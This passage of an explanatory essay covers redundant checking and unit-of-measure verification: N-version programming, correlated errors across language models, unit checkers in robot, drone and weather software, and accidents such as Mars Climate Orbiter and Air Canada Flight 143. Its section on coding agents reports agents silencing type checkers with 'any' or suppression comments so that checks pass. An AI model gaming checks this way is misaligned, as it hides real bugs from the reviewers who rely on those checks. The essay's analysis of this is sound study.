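Despite these failures, coherence has theoretical support. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that choosing coherent behaviour works when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. In this account the method isn't really unsupervised, because its knowledge comes from the pretraining text. This explains why ICM can do well on maths and common misconceptions but not on a private preference for poems about the sun. It also suggests that coherence will be least reliable where the pretraining text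 is mistaken or biased. Whether the text has these flaws would be especially hard to check for moral judgements, to which Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

### Programs written independently

If one author's labels can all contain the same mistake, an obvious remedy is to use several authors. Software engineers tried this long before language models, by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the result by vote. The calculations behind this practice were based on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

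*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The researchers gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

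The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, students had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and some checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that the points are also in line when the angle is 180 degrees. Faults that appeared in only one program included typing errors, such as `y[i]` for `y[j]`. So misunderstandings were more likely than typing errors to go undetected when programs were compared.

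The shared faults occurred across both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. This weakens the objection that the students made the same mistakes because they had similar training. Some supporters of the technique also criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it.

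In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programs failed 18,962 times in total, and in about 80% of these cases every other program was right. A vote would have corrected those failures, so they didn't conclude that voting is useless. But the whole system would still have been much less reliable than the theory predicted.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the same specification, with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

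Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the others must have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. The benefit depends on which programs are in the group, because two programs with the same fault outvote a correct third.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson thought the shared faults they examined didn't come from the specification. If Ron and colleagues are right about the agents, a clearer specification might prevent more errors than adding a fourth or fifth author.

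### Errors that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used two large collections of results on multiple-choice questions:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

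Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to find a second annotator that is both accurate and independent.

If a model grading another model makes the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from their own company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

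Some of the agreement on "wrong" answers may come from faulty answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On one question, the official answer was B and all four models chose D. The paper found signs that models from different companies share confident errors, but its main comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the result wasn't statistically significant.

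### How much a second model helps

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and we accept an answer only when they agree. The error rate among accepted answers depends on how much their mistakes overlap:

| How the models' errors are related | Agree on the right answer | Agree on a wrong answer | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and spread evenly over the wrong options | 64% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
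| The second model is wrong on half of the first's errors, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases | 70% | 6% | 7.9% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The 60% in the middle row comes from Kim and colleagues, while the half is an assumption. With these numbers, a second model cuts the error rate from 20% to about 8%. This is a large improvement, but it leaves four times as many errors as there would be if the two models erred independently.

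Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Llama presumably gave correct answers to many of the questions that Qwen got wrong. Questions without fixed options also allow many more wrong answers.

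Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve their error detector by adding a probe that reads a second model's activations while that model processes the first model's answer. For probes trained and tested on the same kind of question, the average score on self-consistent errors rose from about 0.81 to 0.86. In one comparison on science questions, the first model's probe scored 0.825, a much larger second model's probe 0.874, and the two together 0.879. The larger model's probe achieved most of that gain alone, so adding a second model may help largely because the second model is stronger.

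In Wen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's labels produced lower accuracy on all four tasks than the labels ICM found with Llama. This result is weak evidence against using a second model, because GPT-4o labelled each example separately while ICM also enforced consistency.

A vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since nobody can identify the best model without some trusted answers.

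*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for checking agreement between models from different companies. Its panel of four models was unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and only 6 of 198 difficult science questions. The paper counts four of the six as real shared errors. In one, all four models gave a chemical's enthalpy of formation, a measure of energy, as 1,900 kilojoules per mole instead of the official 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The two figures describe the same quantity, and chemists commonly use the first unit. Each calculation would presumably have passed a unit check, and comparing the models would only have confirmed the result. The unit check could have exposed the mismatch only if it had included the unit that the question's author wanted.

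## What unit checkers have found in software in use

Researchers have run unit checkers on existing software for robots, drones and weather forecasting. The programmers had mostly not written unit labels, so the checkers took units from shared libraries, communication standards, simulators and textbooks. Many of these are anchors, unlike the labels that models wrote and compared with one another in the previous section's experiments. The checkers found real mistakes, but many of the mismatches they reported were harmless.

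Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018), in *phys*, the web page for one of these checkers, show a line that should calculate the straight-line distance to a point:

`err_d = sqrt(err_x * err_x + err_y + err_y)`

The last plus sign should be a multiplication sign. If the point is 3 metres away in one direction and 4 metres in the other, the line gives 4.1 metres instead of 5. A test where `err_y` is 2 metres would pass, because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. A unit checker reports the error whatever the values are, because the line adds metres to square metres.

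### Units from shared robotics libraries

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of shared software that includes standard message formats for positions, speeds and forces. In *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) listed the units of 246 items in seven ROS libraries. For example, they listed one message field in metres per second because the documentation describes it as a velocity and ROS uses metric units by default. The core of the list took three or four days to write. With this list, their tool, Phriky-units, can check any C++ program that uses those libraries, and the program's author doesn't have to label anything.

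The documented units are a good basis for checking. Ore and colleagues also mention a field's name and its use in programs as possible sources for the list, but units from those sources would be less reliable.

They ran Phriky-units on 213 open-source systems, with about 934,000 lines of code, and it found inconsistencies in 11% of them. They then inspected each report:

| Confidence | Real mismatches | False reports | Share false |
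|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 6 | 13% |
| Low | 64 | 107 | 63% |

A report has low confidence if part of the expression has an unknown unit, often because it contains a bare constant.

A "real mismatch" here means the units disagree, whether or not the robot misbehaves. In 33 of the 40 high-confidence cases, a variable received values with different units, which can happen when a programmer reuses a temporary variable. The other seven involved adding or comparing quantities in different units. One mismatch, in a distance formula, was clearly a bug, and the developers fixed it as soon as the researchers asked about it.

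Ore and colleagues also showed eight examples of mismatches to ten robotics researchers from six laboratories and asked whether each mismatch was "problematic". A mismatch could count as problematic even if it only made the code harder to maintain. Of the 80 answers, 45 were "yes", 27 were "maybe" and 8 were "no". The sample is small, but the answers suggest that even robotics experts often can't tell from the code whether a mismatch matters.

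### Adding clues from variable names

Phriky-units can't label a variable that has no connection to a listed library. In *Phys*, Kate, Ore and colleagues extended it with clues from names and arithmetic. Their tool assigns a probability of 0.7 to a unit suggested by a variable's name, then combines this with evidence from the rest of the code. In 30 files, it labelled 500 variables that Phriky-units had left without a unit, and 89% of those labels were right. In the earlier labelling experiment, which used different variables, programmers who relied on a name alone were right about half the time.

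Kate and colleagues compared the tools on 60 files in which Phys had found something. Phriky-units reported 78 mismatches in these files, of which 75 were real. Phys reported 190, of which 156 were real. The additional clues therefore led Phys to 81 more real mismatches and 31 more false reports. Some of the false reports came from misleading names, such as `width` for a number that the program used as a scaling factor.

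One error that only Phys found was in the program for a wheeled robot. The program should have set each wheel's rotation speed in radians per second, but it used the robot's intended speed in metres per second. If the wheels have a radius of 0.1 metres, they should rotate at 10 radians per second to move the robot at 1 metre per second. The program would set them to 1 radian per second, and the robot would move at a tenth of the intended speed. The wheels still turn in the right direction, so the mistake is easy to misdiagnose. Kate and colleagues write that engineers often blame the motor controller and adjust its settings, which can make the robot unstable.

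### Units from drone messages and simulated flights

Phys counts centimetres and metres as the same unit, so it can't detect code that confuses them. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from ArduPilot, a widely used program for controlling drones. The code predicts the vertical distance between a drone and an obstacle after a given time. It multiplies the closing speed by the time to get a distance in metres, subtracts that from the current distance in centimetres, and divides the result by 100.

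Suppose the obstacle is 10 metres below the drone and they are approaching each other at 5 metres per second. After 2 seconds the distance will be zero, but the program calculates (1,000 − 10)/100 and predicts 9.9 metres.

SA4U, the checker that Taylor and colleagues built, has two sources of units. One is the definition of MAVLink, a standard for messages between drones and the computers that control them. MAVLink gives distances in metres in more than 450 fields and in centimetres in 35 others, so programmers can easily confuse them. The other source is a simulated flight. SA4U records the program's variables about once a second while the drone takes off, visits eight points and lands. It then compares them with the simulator's own values, whose units are known:

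- If a variable always stays close to the altitude in metres, SA4U labels it in metres.
- If it is always about 100 times the altitude in metres, SA4U labels it in centimetres.
- If it predicts an altitude that the drone later reaches, as a target altitude does, it gets the same unit as the altitude.

The simulator supplies evidence that doesn't come from the programmer, but it shows what a variable contains, which may not be what they intended. If a variable meant for metres contains centimetres, SA4U will label it as centimetres, and the mistake will cause a conflict only where another part of the program needs metres.

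SA4U found 14 new bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, another drone program. It also found 5 of 6 known bugs. To estimate how many reports were false, Taylor and colleagues inspected the results for five random files. Of the 32 reports, 20 were real, counting duplicates, so about 38% were false. Some were false because SA4U had inferred the wrong unit, and others because it didn't recognise a function that the program had used to convert the units correctly.

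At least 12 of the 14 new bugs involved a *frame of reference*, the position or direction from which the program measures a quantity. For example, one altitude may be the height above the launch site and another the height above the ground below. Both can be in metres, so their ordinary unit labels would match. SA4U found these bugs because its labels include the frame as well as the unit. One exception was a bug in a GPS driver, which failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds.

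Even these more detailed labels leave most bugs undetected. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which unit errors made up just over 10% of bugs in drone software. If a unit check missed the other 90%, *f* in the earlier formula would be about 0.9, and a pass would lower the chance of a bug only from 50% to 47%, even with perfect labels. This estimate is rough because it treats each bug as a separate piece of wrong work and counts only bugs that people found.

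A checker's report can also suggest a repair. In *Dimensional Analysis Made Easy* (Taylor, 2024), a drone program compares a height difference in centimetres with a limit in metres, so it treats the drone as too far away at a hundredth of the intended height. The corrected line multiplies the limit by 100. This repair changes the calculation, not the labels, so it can't hide the bug as relabelling the limit could. It is correct only if the limit is in metres, which the programmer indicated by ending its name in `_M`.

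### Deliberate mismatches

Programmers sometimes know that the units disagree and write the code that way on purpose. Canelas, Tabor and colleagues (2024), in *Is it a Bug?*, examined 180 mismatches that Phys had reported in robot software. They divided the real ones into three classes and eight categories:

| Class | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | General programming mistake | Typing `dth`, a change in angle, instead of `vth`, a speed of rotation |
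| Unintentional | Message misuse | Sending a difference between positions in a message meant for velocities |
| Unforced | Constant reuse | Using one `max_velocity` to limit both metres per second and radians per second |
| Unforced | Message abuse | Storing an angle in an unused height field |
| Paradigmatic | Differential drive | Subtracting a speed of rotation from a forward speed |
| Paradigmatic | Geometry by hand | Adding the sine of an angle to a position |
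| Paradigmatic | Control | Setting a speed of rotation to a constant times an error in angle |
| Paradigmatic | Small-angle approximation | Using a small angle in place of its sine |

Unforced mismatches are deliberate but avoidable. "Paradigmatic" ones come from standard methods in robotics. A minority of the mismatches were general programming mistakes, and only one was in the small-angle category.

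A *differential-drive* robot steers by moving its left and right wheels at different speeds. To travel forward at speed *v* while turning left at a rate *ω*, its left wheel must move at

$$v_{\text{left}} = v - \frac{b}{2}\,\omega$$

where *b* is the distance between the wheels. The turning rate is in radians per second, and multiplying it by a length gives metres per second, so the units agree. But programmers often leave out the length:

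`left_vel = msg.linear.x - msg.angular.z`

This line subtracts radians per second from metres per second, so a checker reports a mismatch. The result is correct if the wheels are 2 metres apart. If they are half a metre apart, the robot turns four times as fast as commanded. The error is harmless if a person steers with a joystick and gets used to the response, or if another part of the program rescales the command.

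The full formula shows that programmers can avoid this mismatch, though Canelas and colleagues consider it unavoidable and want checkers to ignore it. They are right that it is often deliberate and that the robot can work well despite it. One researcher in Ore and colleagues' survey said of a similar mismatch, "If the angular radius is unity, then OK, otherwise could lead to error".

The same two units conflict in the slow robot that Phys found and in a joystick-controlled robot. The missing wheel radius caused a bug in the slow robot's program, but a missing distance between the wheels may do no harm in the joystick-controlled one. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that a program is wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the robot uses the result, as well as the units.

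Several of the other paradigmatic mismatches also disappear if the code includes a constant with the right unit. In the control example, the program multiplies an angle error by a constant to get a speed of rotation. The units are consistent if the constant is labelled "per second". That label would be correct for a working controller, but a labelled constant can also make a wrong formula pass, as we saw with `v = (t / x) * 1`. Automatically ignoring the differential-drive pattern has a similar risk, because a robot that must follow exact commands would turn at the wrong rate and the checker would not report it.

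Researchers also disagree about which reports are false. Kate and colleagues counted two reports about a variable called `max_velocity` as false because the program used it for both forward speed and rotation. Canelas and colleagues, citing the same file, treat this kind of reuse as a real but unforced mismatch. The shares of false reports in different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

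### A weather model

Comments in scientific programs often give the units of variables. To test CamFort on such a program, Danish and colleagues chose three files from the Weather Research and Forecasting Model, which has more than half a million lines of Fortran. They took units from the comments, then filled the gaps by alternating between CamFort's inferences and the textbooks and papers that described the calculations.

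In one file, this process revealed a line meant to convert grams to micrograms that multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, making the result too small by a factor of a trillion.

A unit check can't identify this mistake, just as it can't identify the mistyped number of feet per metre. If the constant is dimensionless, the right and wrong factors both fail, since grams and micrograms are different units. If the constant is labelled "micrograms per gram", both pass. To recognise the error, a person had to know that the input was in grams, the output was in micrograms, and a gram is a million micrograms.

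Multiplying by 10⁻⁶ correctly converts micrograms to grams, so a model that inferred the unit labels from the line itself might well swap them, and the checker would then miss the error. Danish and colleagues avoided this by using the comments and textbooks. The textbooks are better evidence than the comments, because the programmer who wrote the code may also have written the comments.

The second file was a 127-line model of the upper ocean. Danish and colleagues added 25 labels, at least a third of which CamFort could have inferred, and found a contradiction among variables that held intermediate results for wind speed. They couldn't have found it by labelling only the critical variables.

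In the third file, CamFort reported a harmless mismatch. An equation for how fast pressure changes with temperature used a temperature change in kelvins in one term and in degrees Celsius in another. The result was still correct because a change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius. If the equation had used temperatures instead of temperature changes, the kelvin and Celsius values would have differed by 273.15.

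Danish, Allamanis and colleagues, in *Learning units-of-measure from scientific code* (2019), proposed using machine learning to suggest units from names and comments, leaving the final choice to the programmer. They warn that `TEMP` may mean "temperature" or "temporary". They also suggest giving the system a list of common constants and conversion factors, which could in principle let a checker recognise 10⁶ as the number of micrograms in a gram and flag 10⁻⁶ used in its place.

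### Units that fit the code

If a program has few labels, a checker can look for any set of units that satisfies the program's equations. In *Precise inference of expressive units of measurement types*, Xiang, Luo and Dietl (2020) present PUnits, a Java tool that can check existing labels, test whether a consistent set exists, or write one into the program. PUnits gets its outside information from specifications they wrote for commonly used functions in Java's standard library. They analysed 234,000 lines from eight open-source scientific projects and found unit errors that a method based on a special library for quantities with units had missed.

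Xiang and colleagues warn that a valid set of units "does not guarantee that the inferred specification expresses design intent". Suppose a program reads an angle that the user enters in degrees and passes it directly to Java's sine function, which requires radians. If nobody has labelled the input, a tool can infer that it is in radians, and the program passes the check. To detect the mistake, the tool also needs a separate indication that the input is in degrees, such as a label in the documentation for the input form. Xiang and colleagues therefore consider it essential that people can inspect the units PUnits writes.

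### Coding agents and type-checker bypasses

A programmer can silence a type error by using the catch-all type `any` or by adding a *suppression comment*, which makes the checker ignore a line. Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs, can do the same when told to make a check pass.

In open-source TypeScript projects, coding agents appear to bypass the type checker, with `any` or by other means, more often than human developers do. There don't seem to be reliable figures for how often either group does this to hide a real mistake. Counting bypasses wouldn't provide them, because agents and people may work on different tasks and a bypass is sometimes correct. Whether a project accepts the change is also a poor measure, because the reviewer may have relied on the type checker's result.

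Some tools use bypasses by design. *Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (2025) describes PyTIR, which has a model add types to Python projects, aiming for a set that the type checker mypy accepts. If a new type causes a mypy error, PyTIR removes it and usually gives the model the error message and asks for another type. If the conflict persists, PyTIR uses `Any`.

PyTIR also treats the new type as wrong when it is so narrow that it causes errors where other code calls the function. As with TypeWriter's repairs, this is reasonable if the existing program works, but if the call is wrong, replacing the type with `Any` hides the mistake.

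*CodeCureAgent* (2025) applies a similar approach to warnings from a general code analyser. One agent decides whether a warning is real. A second agent tries to fix the code if it is and suppresses the warning if it isn't, sometimes by adding the comment `//NOSONAR`, which turns off every warning on that line. If the first agent wrongly dismisses a warning, the bug remains and the check passes. Even if the dismissal is correct, the comment can hide a different problem that someone later introduces on the same line.

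Suppression is sometimes the right response, because many of the unit checkers' reports were false. A reviewer can also search for suppression comments and ask for a reason. A catch-all type is harder to assess, because it may be a deliberate choice, a gap in the model's understanding or a way to remove an error.

An agent can also make a check pass by changing the program. When agents add types to old projects, *AgenticTyper* (2026) guards against this by comparing the compiled output before and after. In a language such as TypeScript, the compiler removes the types, so adding them shouldn't change the output. If the output is identical, the agent hasn't changed what the program does. But the output would also be identical if the agent had labelled everything `any`, so the comparison can't show that the types are right.

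## Accidents caused by unit errors

Unit checkers mostly find mistakes before they do much harm. After an accident, investigators start from the damage and trace who supplied each number and what unit they thought it had. Official inquiries into the loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999 and an airliner's emergency landing in 1983 give enough detail to test whether a consistency check would have caught the error. In both cases, the answer depends on whether the person labelling a number wrote its actual unit or the unit the next step needed.

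### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built and operated the spacecraft, and a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory navigated it. On 23 September 1999, the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit. Controllers lost its signal as it passed behind Mars, 49 seconds earlier than expected, and never regained it.

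NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the spacecraft's loss to a data file. The spacecraft used flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel made momentum build up in the wheels, and the spacecraft had to fire small thrusters to remove that momentum. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know how strong the push was.

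The strength of such a push is its *impulse*, which is force multiplied by time. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification, a document that defined the file's format and units, required newton-seconds. The program wrote pound-force seconds, and one pound-force is about 4.45 newtons:

$$1\ \mathrm{lbf\cdot s} = 4.45\ \mathrm{N\cdot s}$$

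An impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds therefore went into the file as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second, so the navigators' model included only about 22% of each impulse.

The individual errors were small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over every day so that the effect of the sunlight would cancel out. They later dropped the plan and didn't tell the navigators. The estimates of how close the spacecraft would come to Mars fell as it approached:

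| Estimate of the closest approach | Height above Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction | 226 km |
| Estimates in the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine fired | as low as 110 km |
| Estimate after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The engineers thought the spacecraft could survive at altitudes as low as 80 km. It descended to 57 km and either broke up in the atmosphere or flew back out into an orbit around the Sun.

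### The Doppler discrepancies

The navigators also had evidence from outside the file. The frequency of a spacecraft's radio signal shifts with its speed towards or away from Earth (the Doppler shift), so they could compare the spacecraft's predicted motion with its observed motion.

Formatting errors made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators estimated the effect of each thruster firing themselves, using firing times they received by email. They started using the repaired files in April 1999, and within about a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the thrusters. An outside observation had therefore contradicted the file five months before the spacecraft reached Mars.

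One reason the navigators didn't find the cause is geometric. If a push changes the spacecraft's velocity by Δv, at an angle θ to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, the Doppler shift reveals only

$$\Delta v \cos\theta$$

Most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. For example, a push of 10 millimetres per second at 85 degrees to it would appear in the signal as less than 1 millimetre per second. Most of the thrust was also at right angles to the flight path, and the unmodelled part brought the spacecraft closer to Mars than the navigators estimated.

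As the spacecraft approached, the navigators calculated its path from Doppler data, from distance measurements, and from both together. The Doppler-only path was consistently closer to the planet. All three calculations presumably used the same thruster file, so even close agreement among them would have been weak evidence that the file was right. But they disagreed, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The navigators reported the Doppler discrepancies only informally and relied on email instead of the project's anomaly-reporting system. The navigation team was also understaffed, and its organisation was running three Mars missions at once.

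The spacecraft's onboard software also calculated the velocity change from each firing, correctly and in metric units, and routinely sent the results to Earth. The navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA thinks an early comparison of these results with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake. Comparing them with the ground program's results would probably have been more revealing, because a consistent mismatch by a factor of 4.45 would have suggested a mix-up between pounds and newtons to many engineers.

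Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an extra course correction to raise the spacecraft's path. They hadn't prepared for one, and the sequence of commands already on board left no time for it. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the unit error was discovered two days later.

### Whether a unit check would have saved the orbiter

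The mistake lay in the thruster performance data, which the ground program used in English units. To see what a checker would have done, suppose that the program multiplied the impulse of one thruster pulse, `c`, by the number of pulses, `n`:

`impulse = c * n`

The real program was more complicated, but the units work the same way. The label on `impulse` is newton-seconds, which is an anchor because it comes from the interface specification. The number stored in `c` is in pound-force seconds, whatever its label.

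| What the programmer writes | Check | Numbers in the file |
|---|---|---|
| `c` in pound-force seconds | fails | none until someone fixes the program |
| `c` in newton-seconds | passes | wrong |
| `c` without a label, so that the checker infers newton-seconds | passes | wrong |
| `c` in pound-force seconds, times 4.45 newtons per pound-force | passes | right |
| `c` in pound-force seconds, times 1 "newton per pound-force" | passes | wrong |

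In the third row, only `impulse` is labelled. With one label, one equation and two unknown units, the number of redundant labels is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so no conflict is possible. Labelling `c` as well raises the number to one, but this exposes the error only if the programmer gets the label from the thruster data. A programmer who looks up what the file requires and labels `c` to match produces the case in the second row.

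F# might not have prevented the accident. It treats an unlabelled constant as dimensionless, so it would reject the third row, but the programmer could then add the right label or the wrong one. A checker that compared only dimensions would pass every row.

A model that wrote this program from the interface specification alone would probably label `c` in newton-seconds, because that is the only unit the specification mentions. If the model also had the thruster manufacturer's data sheet, and the sheet gave the unit, the two documents would fix the units at both ends of the calculation. Only a labelled constant, as in the last row, could then hide the conflict.

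The error also crossed from one program to another. Suppose the programmer had labelled everything in the ground program, including the output, in pound-force seconds, and the navigators had labelled everything in theirs in newton-seconds. A checker run on each program separately would pass both, because the file passed between them contained only numbers, without units. The checker would find the conflict only if somebody entered the specification's unit where the file is written or read. The specification was available, but NASA found that the ground software's developers hadn't used it properly when writing or testing the program.

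### Air Canada Flight 143

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton with a stop in Ottawa ran out of fuel in the air. The 767 was new to the airline, and its gauges measured fuel in kilograms, while most of the airline's other aircraft used pounds. This plane's fuel gauges were blank, so the crew and maintenance technicians had to measure the fuel by hand.

They used measuring sticks under the wings, which gave the depth of fuel in centimetres, and looked up the volume in a table. The two tanks held 3,758 and 3,924 litres, or 7,682 litres in total. To convert this volume to a weight, the first officer asked the man refuelling the aircraft for the fuel's "specific gravity" and received the figure 1.77. Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, reconstructs the probable calculation and compares it with the correct one:

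| Step | Calculation in Montreal | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on board | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Fuel still needed | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 "kg" | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Litres to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 4,917 | 16,120 ÷ 1.77 × 2.2 = 20,036 |

The aircraft took on 5,000 litres of fuel, a quarter of what it needed. The crew used the correct fuel density in pounds per litre, 1.77, but treated the resulting weight as kilograms. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so they overestimated the weight of the fuel.

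The name "specific gravity" made the mistake easier to make. Specific gravity is the density of a liquid divided by the density of water, so it has no unit. Because a litre of water weighs about a kilogram, a liquid's specific gravity is roughly its weight in kilograms per litre, which for jet fuel is about 0.8. The first officer believed that multiplying litres by the specific gravity would give kilograms, and with a true specific gravity he would have been right. But for every Air Canada aircraft, the fuelling companies supplied the figure in pounds per litre, labelled "specific gravity" and without a unit.

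### Why checking the calculation again didn't help

Several people worked on the figures in Montreal. Captain Pearson checked them with a circular slide rule and correctly found them "mathematically accurate". A technician, Ouellet, suspected that the result had to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he didn't know the exact factor, ran out of paper, and left the others to finish.

After refuelling, they measured the tanks again. If the tanks then held 7,682 + 5,000 = 12,682 litres, multiplying by 1.77 gives 22,447, slightly more than the 22,300 that the flight plan required. The fuel actually weighed about 10,200 kilograms.

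In Ottawa, technicians measured the fuel again and found 11,430 litres. Pearson asked for the specific gravity again, and the fueller there gave 1.78. Multiplying the two gives 20,345, which one technician remembered as over 20,000 "units of fuel". The crew accepted the figure because it was about what they expected after the short flight from Montreal.

These repetitions could have exposed a misread stick, a leak or a slip in the multiplication, but not the wrong conversion factor, because every calculation used nearly the same one. The figure in Ottawa came from a different fuelling company, but that company was also supplying what Air Canada normally requested. In the earlier probability model, the share of errors copied into the check, *c*, was effectively 1 for this mistake, however many people took part.

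A different crew had done the same kind of calculation correctly that morning, before the aircraft left Edmonton. Their captain knew from experience that the factor for kilograms was about 0.8, whereas the people in Montreal and Ottawa relied on the fueller for the number.

### Putting units on the fuel calculation

Writing the correct unit next to 1.77 would have exposed the error at the subtraction:

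$$22{,}300\ \mathrm{kg} - 13{,}597\ \mathrm{lb}$$

A unit checker would have rejected this calculation until somebody converted one of the weights. But if the author had labelled 1.77 "kilograms per litre", all the units would have matched and the aircraft would still have left with less than half the fuel it needed.

There is a less obvious way to pass. Suppose the author takes the name at face value and labels 1.77 as a pure number. Multiplying it by litres gives litres, which can't be subtracted from kilograms, so the check fails. The usual way to get a weight from a specific gravity is to multiply by the density of water, 1 kilogram per litre:

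$$7{,}682\ \mathrm{L} \times 1.77 \times 1\ \mathrm{kg/L} = 13{,}597\ \mathrm{kg}$$

The check now passes. This repair would be correct for a real specific gravity, so a reviewer could easily approve it, and a model used to clear the error might well produce it.

The size of the number was a better clue than its unit. Jet fuel is lighter than water, so its specific gravity must be below 1. A unit checker doesn't test for this, but a person who knew what specific gravity meant could have rejected 1.77 immediately. The crew's flight operations manual also contained the conversion formula and gave the fuel's specific gravity as 0.80.

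Other Air Canada manuals would have been less reliable anchors. Lockwood found that the 767 maintenance instructions required technicians to write the fuel quantity on a placard in pounds, although the aircraft's gauges showed kilograms. A fuel supplier's superintendent testified that the fuelling manual gave the specific gravity as .8 in some places and 8.0 in others.

Working fuel gauges would normally have revealed the calculation error before take-off, but all of them were blank, and Air Canada's own rules prohibited flying in that condition. The first independent evidence of the error therefore came at 41,000 feet, when a fuel pump triggered a low-pressure warning. Both engines soon stopped. Pearson, who also flew gliders, landed the aircraft on a disused military runway at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely.

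Lockwood calls it "simplistic and inaccurate" to blame the accident on a metric mix-up. The airline had neither trained anyone involved to do the conversion nor clearly assigned the job, and misunderstandings about the gauges had led Pearson to think he could safely fly without them. A unit check could have corrected the fuel figure but not these other failures.

The inquiry's recommendations, reproduced in the FAA's *Recommendations PartV* (2024), emphasized using one unit throughout the airline more than the choice of unit. If every aircraft had used pounds, the unlabelled 1.77 would have been right. A common unit makes mix-ups less likely even when nobody writes a label, but it provides no way to detect those that still happen.

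### A price feed in early 2026

A more recent error occurred in code that an AI tool had helped write. Moonwell is a blockchain lending service where borrowers put up one kind of token as security for a loan in another. It gets the current price of each token from an *oracle*, a service that brings outside data onto the blockchain.

The lending protocol Moonwell priced the token cbETH at just over a dollar when its market price was about $2,200, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. People and automated traders quickly exploited the difference, leaving Moonwell with $1.78 million in bad debt. A different mispriced asset had cost it almost $3.7 million the previous November.

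The wrong price suggests a missing conversion. cbETH represents staked ETH and is worth slightly more than one ETH, so its price in ETH is just over 1. A program that read this ratio as a dollar price would get just over a dollar. The correct calculation also needs the price of ETH:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ETH}}{\mathrm{cbETH}} \times \frac{\mathrm{USD}}{\mathrm{ETH}} = \frac{\mathrm{USD}}{\mathrm{cbETH}}$$

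In round numbers, 1.1 × 2,000 gives $2,200, and leaving out the second factor gives $1.10.

If this was the cause, a unit check could have caught it, provided that the labels treated ETH and dollars as different units. The label for such a feed can be checked against its public page. Chainlink's *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, the page for one of them, lists cbETH as the base asset and ETH as the quote asset, so the number is in ETH per cbETH. But the check would have passed if the author had assumed that any price feed was in dollars and labelled it that way, or if both numbers had the general label "price".

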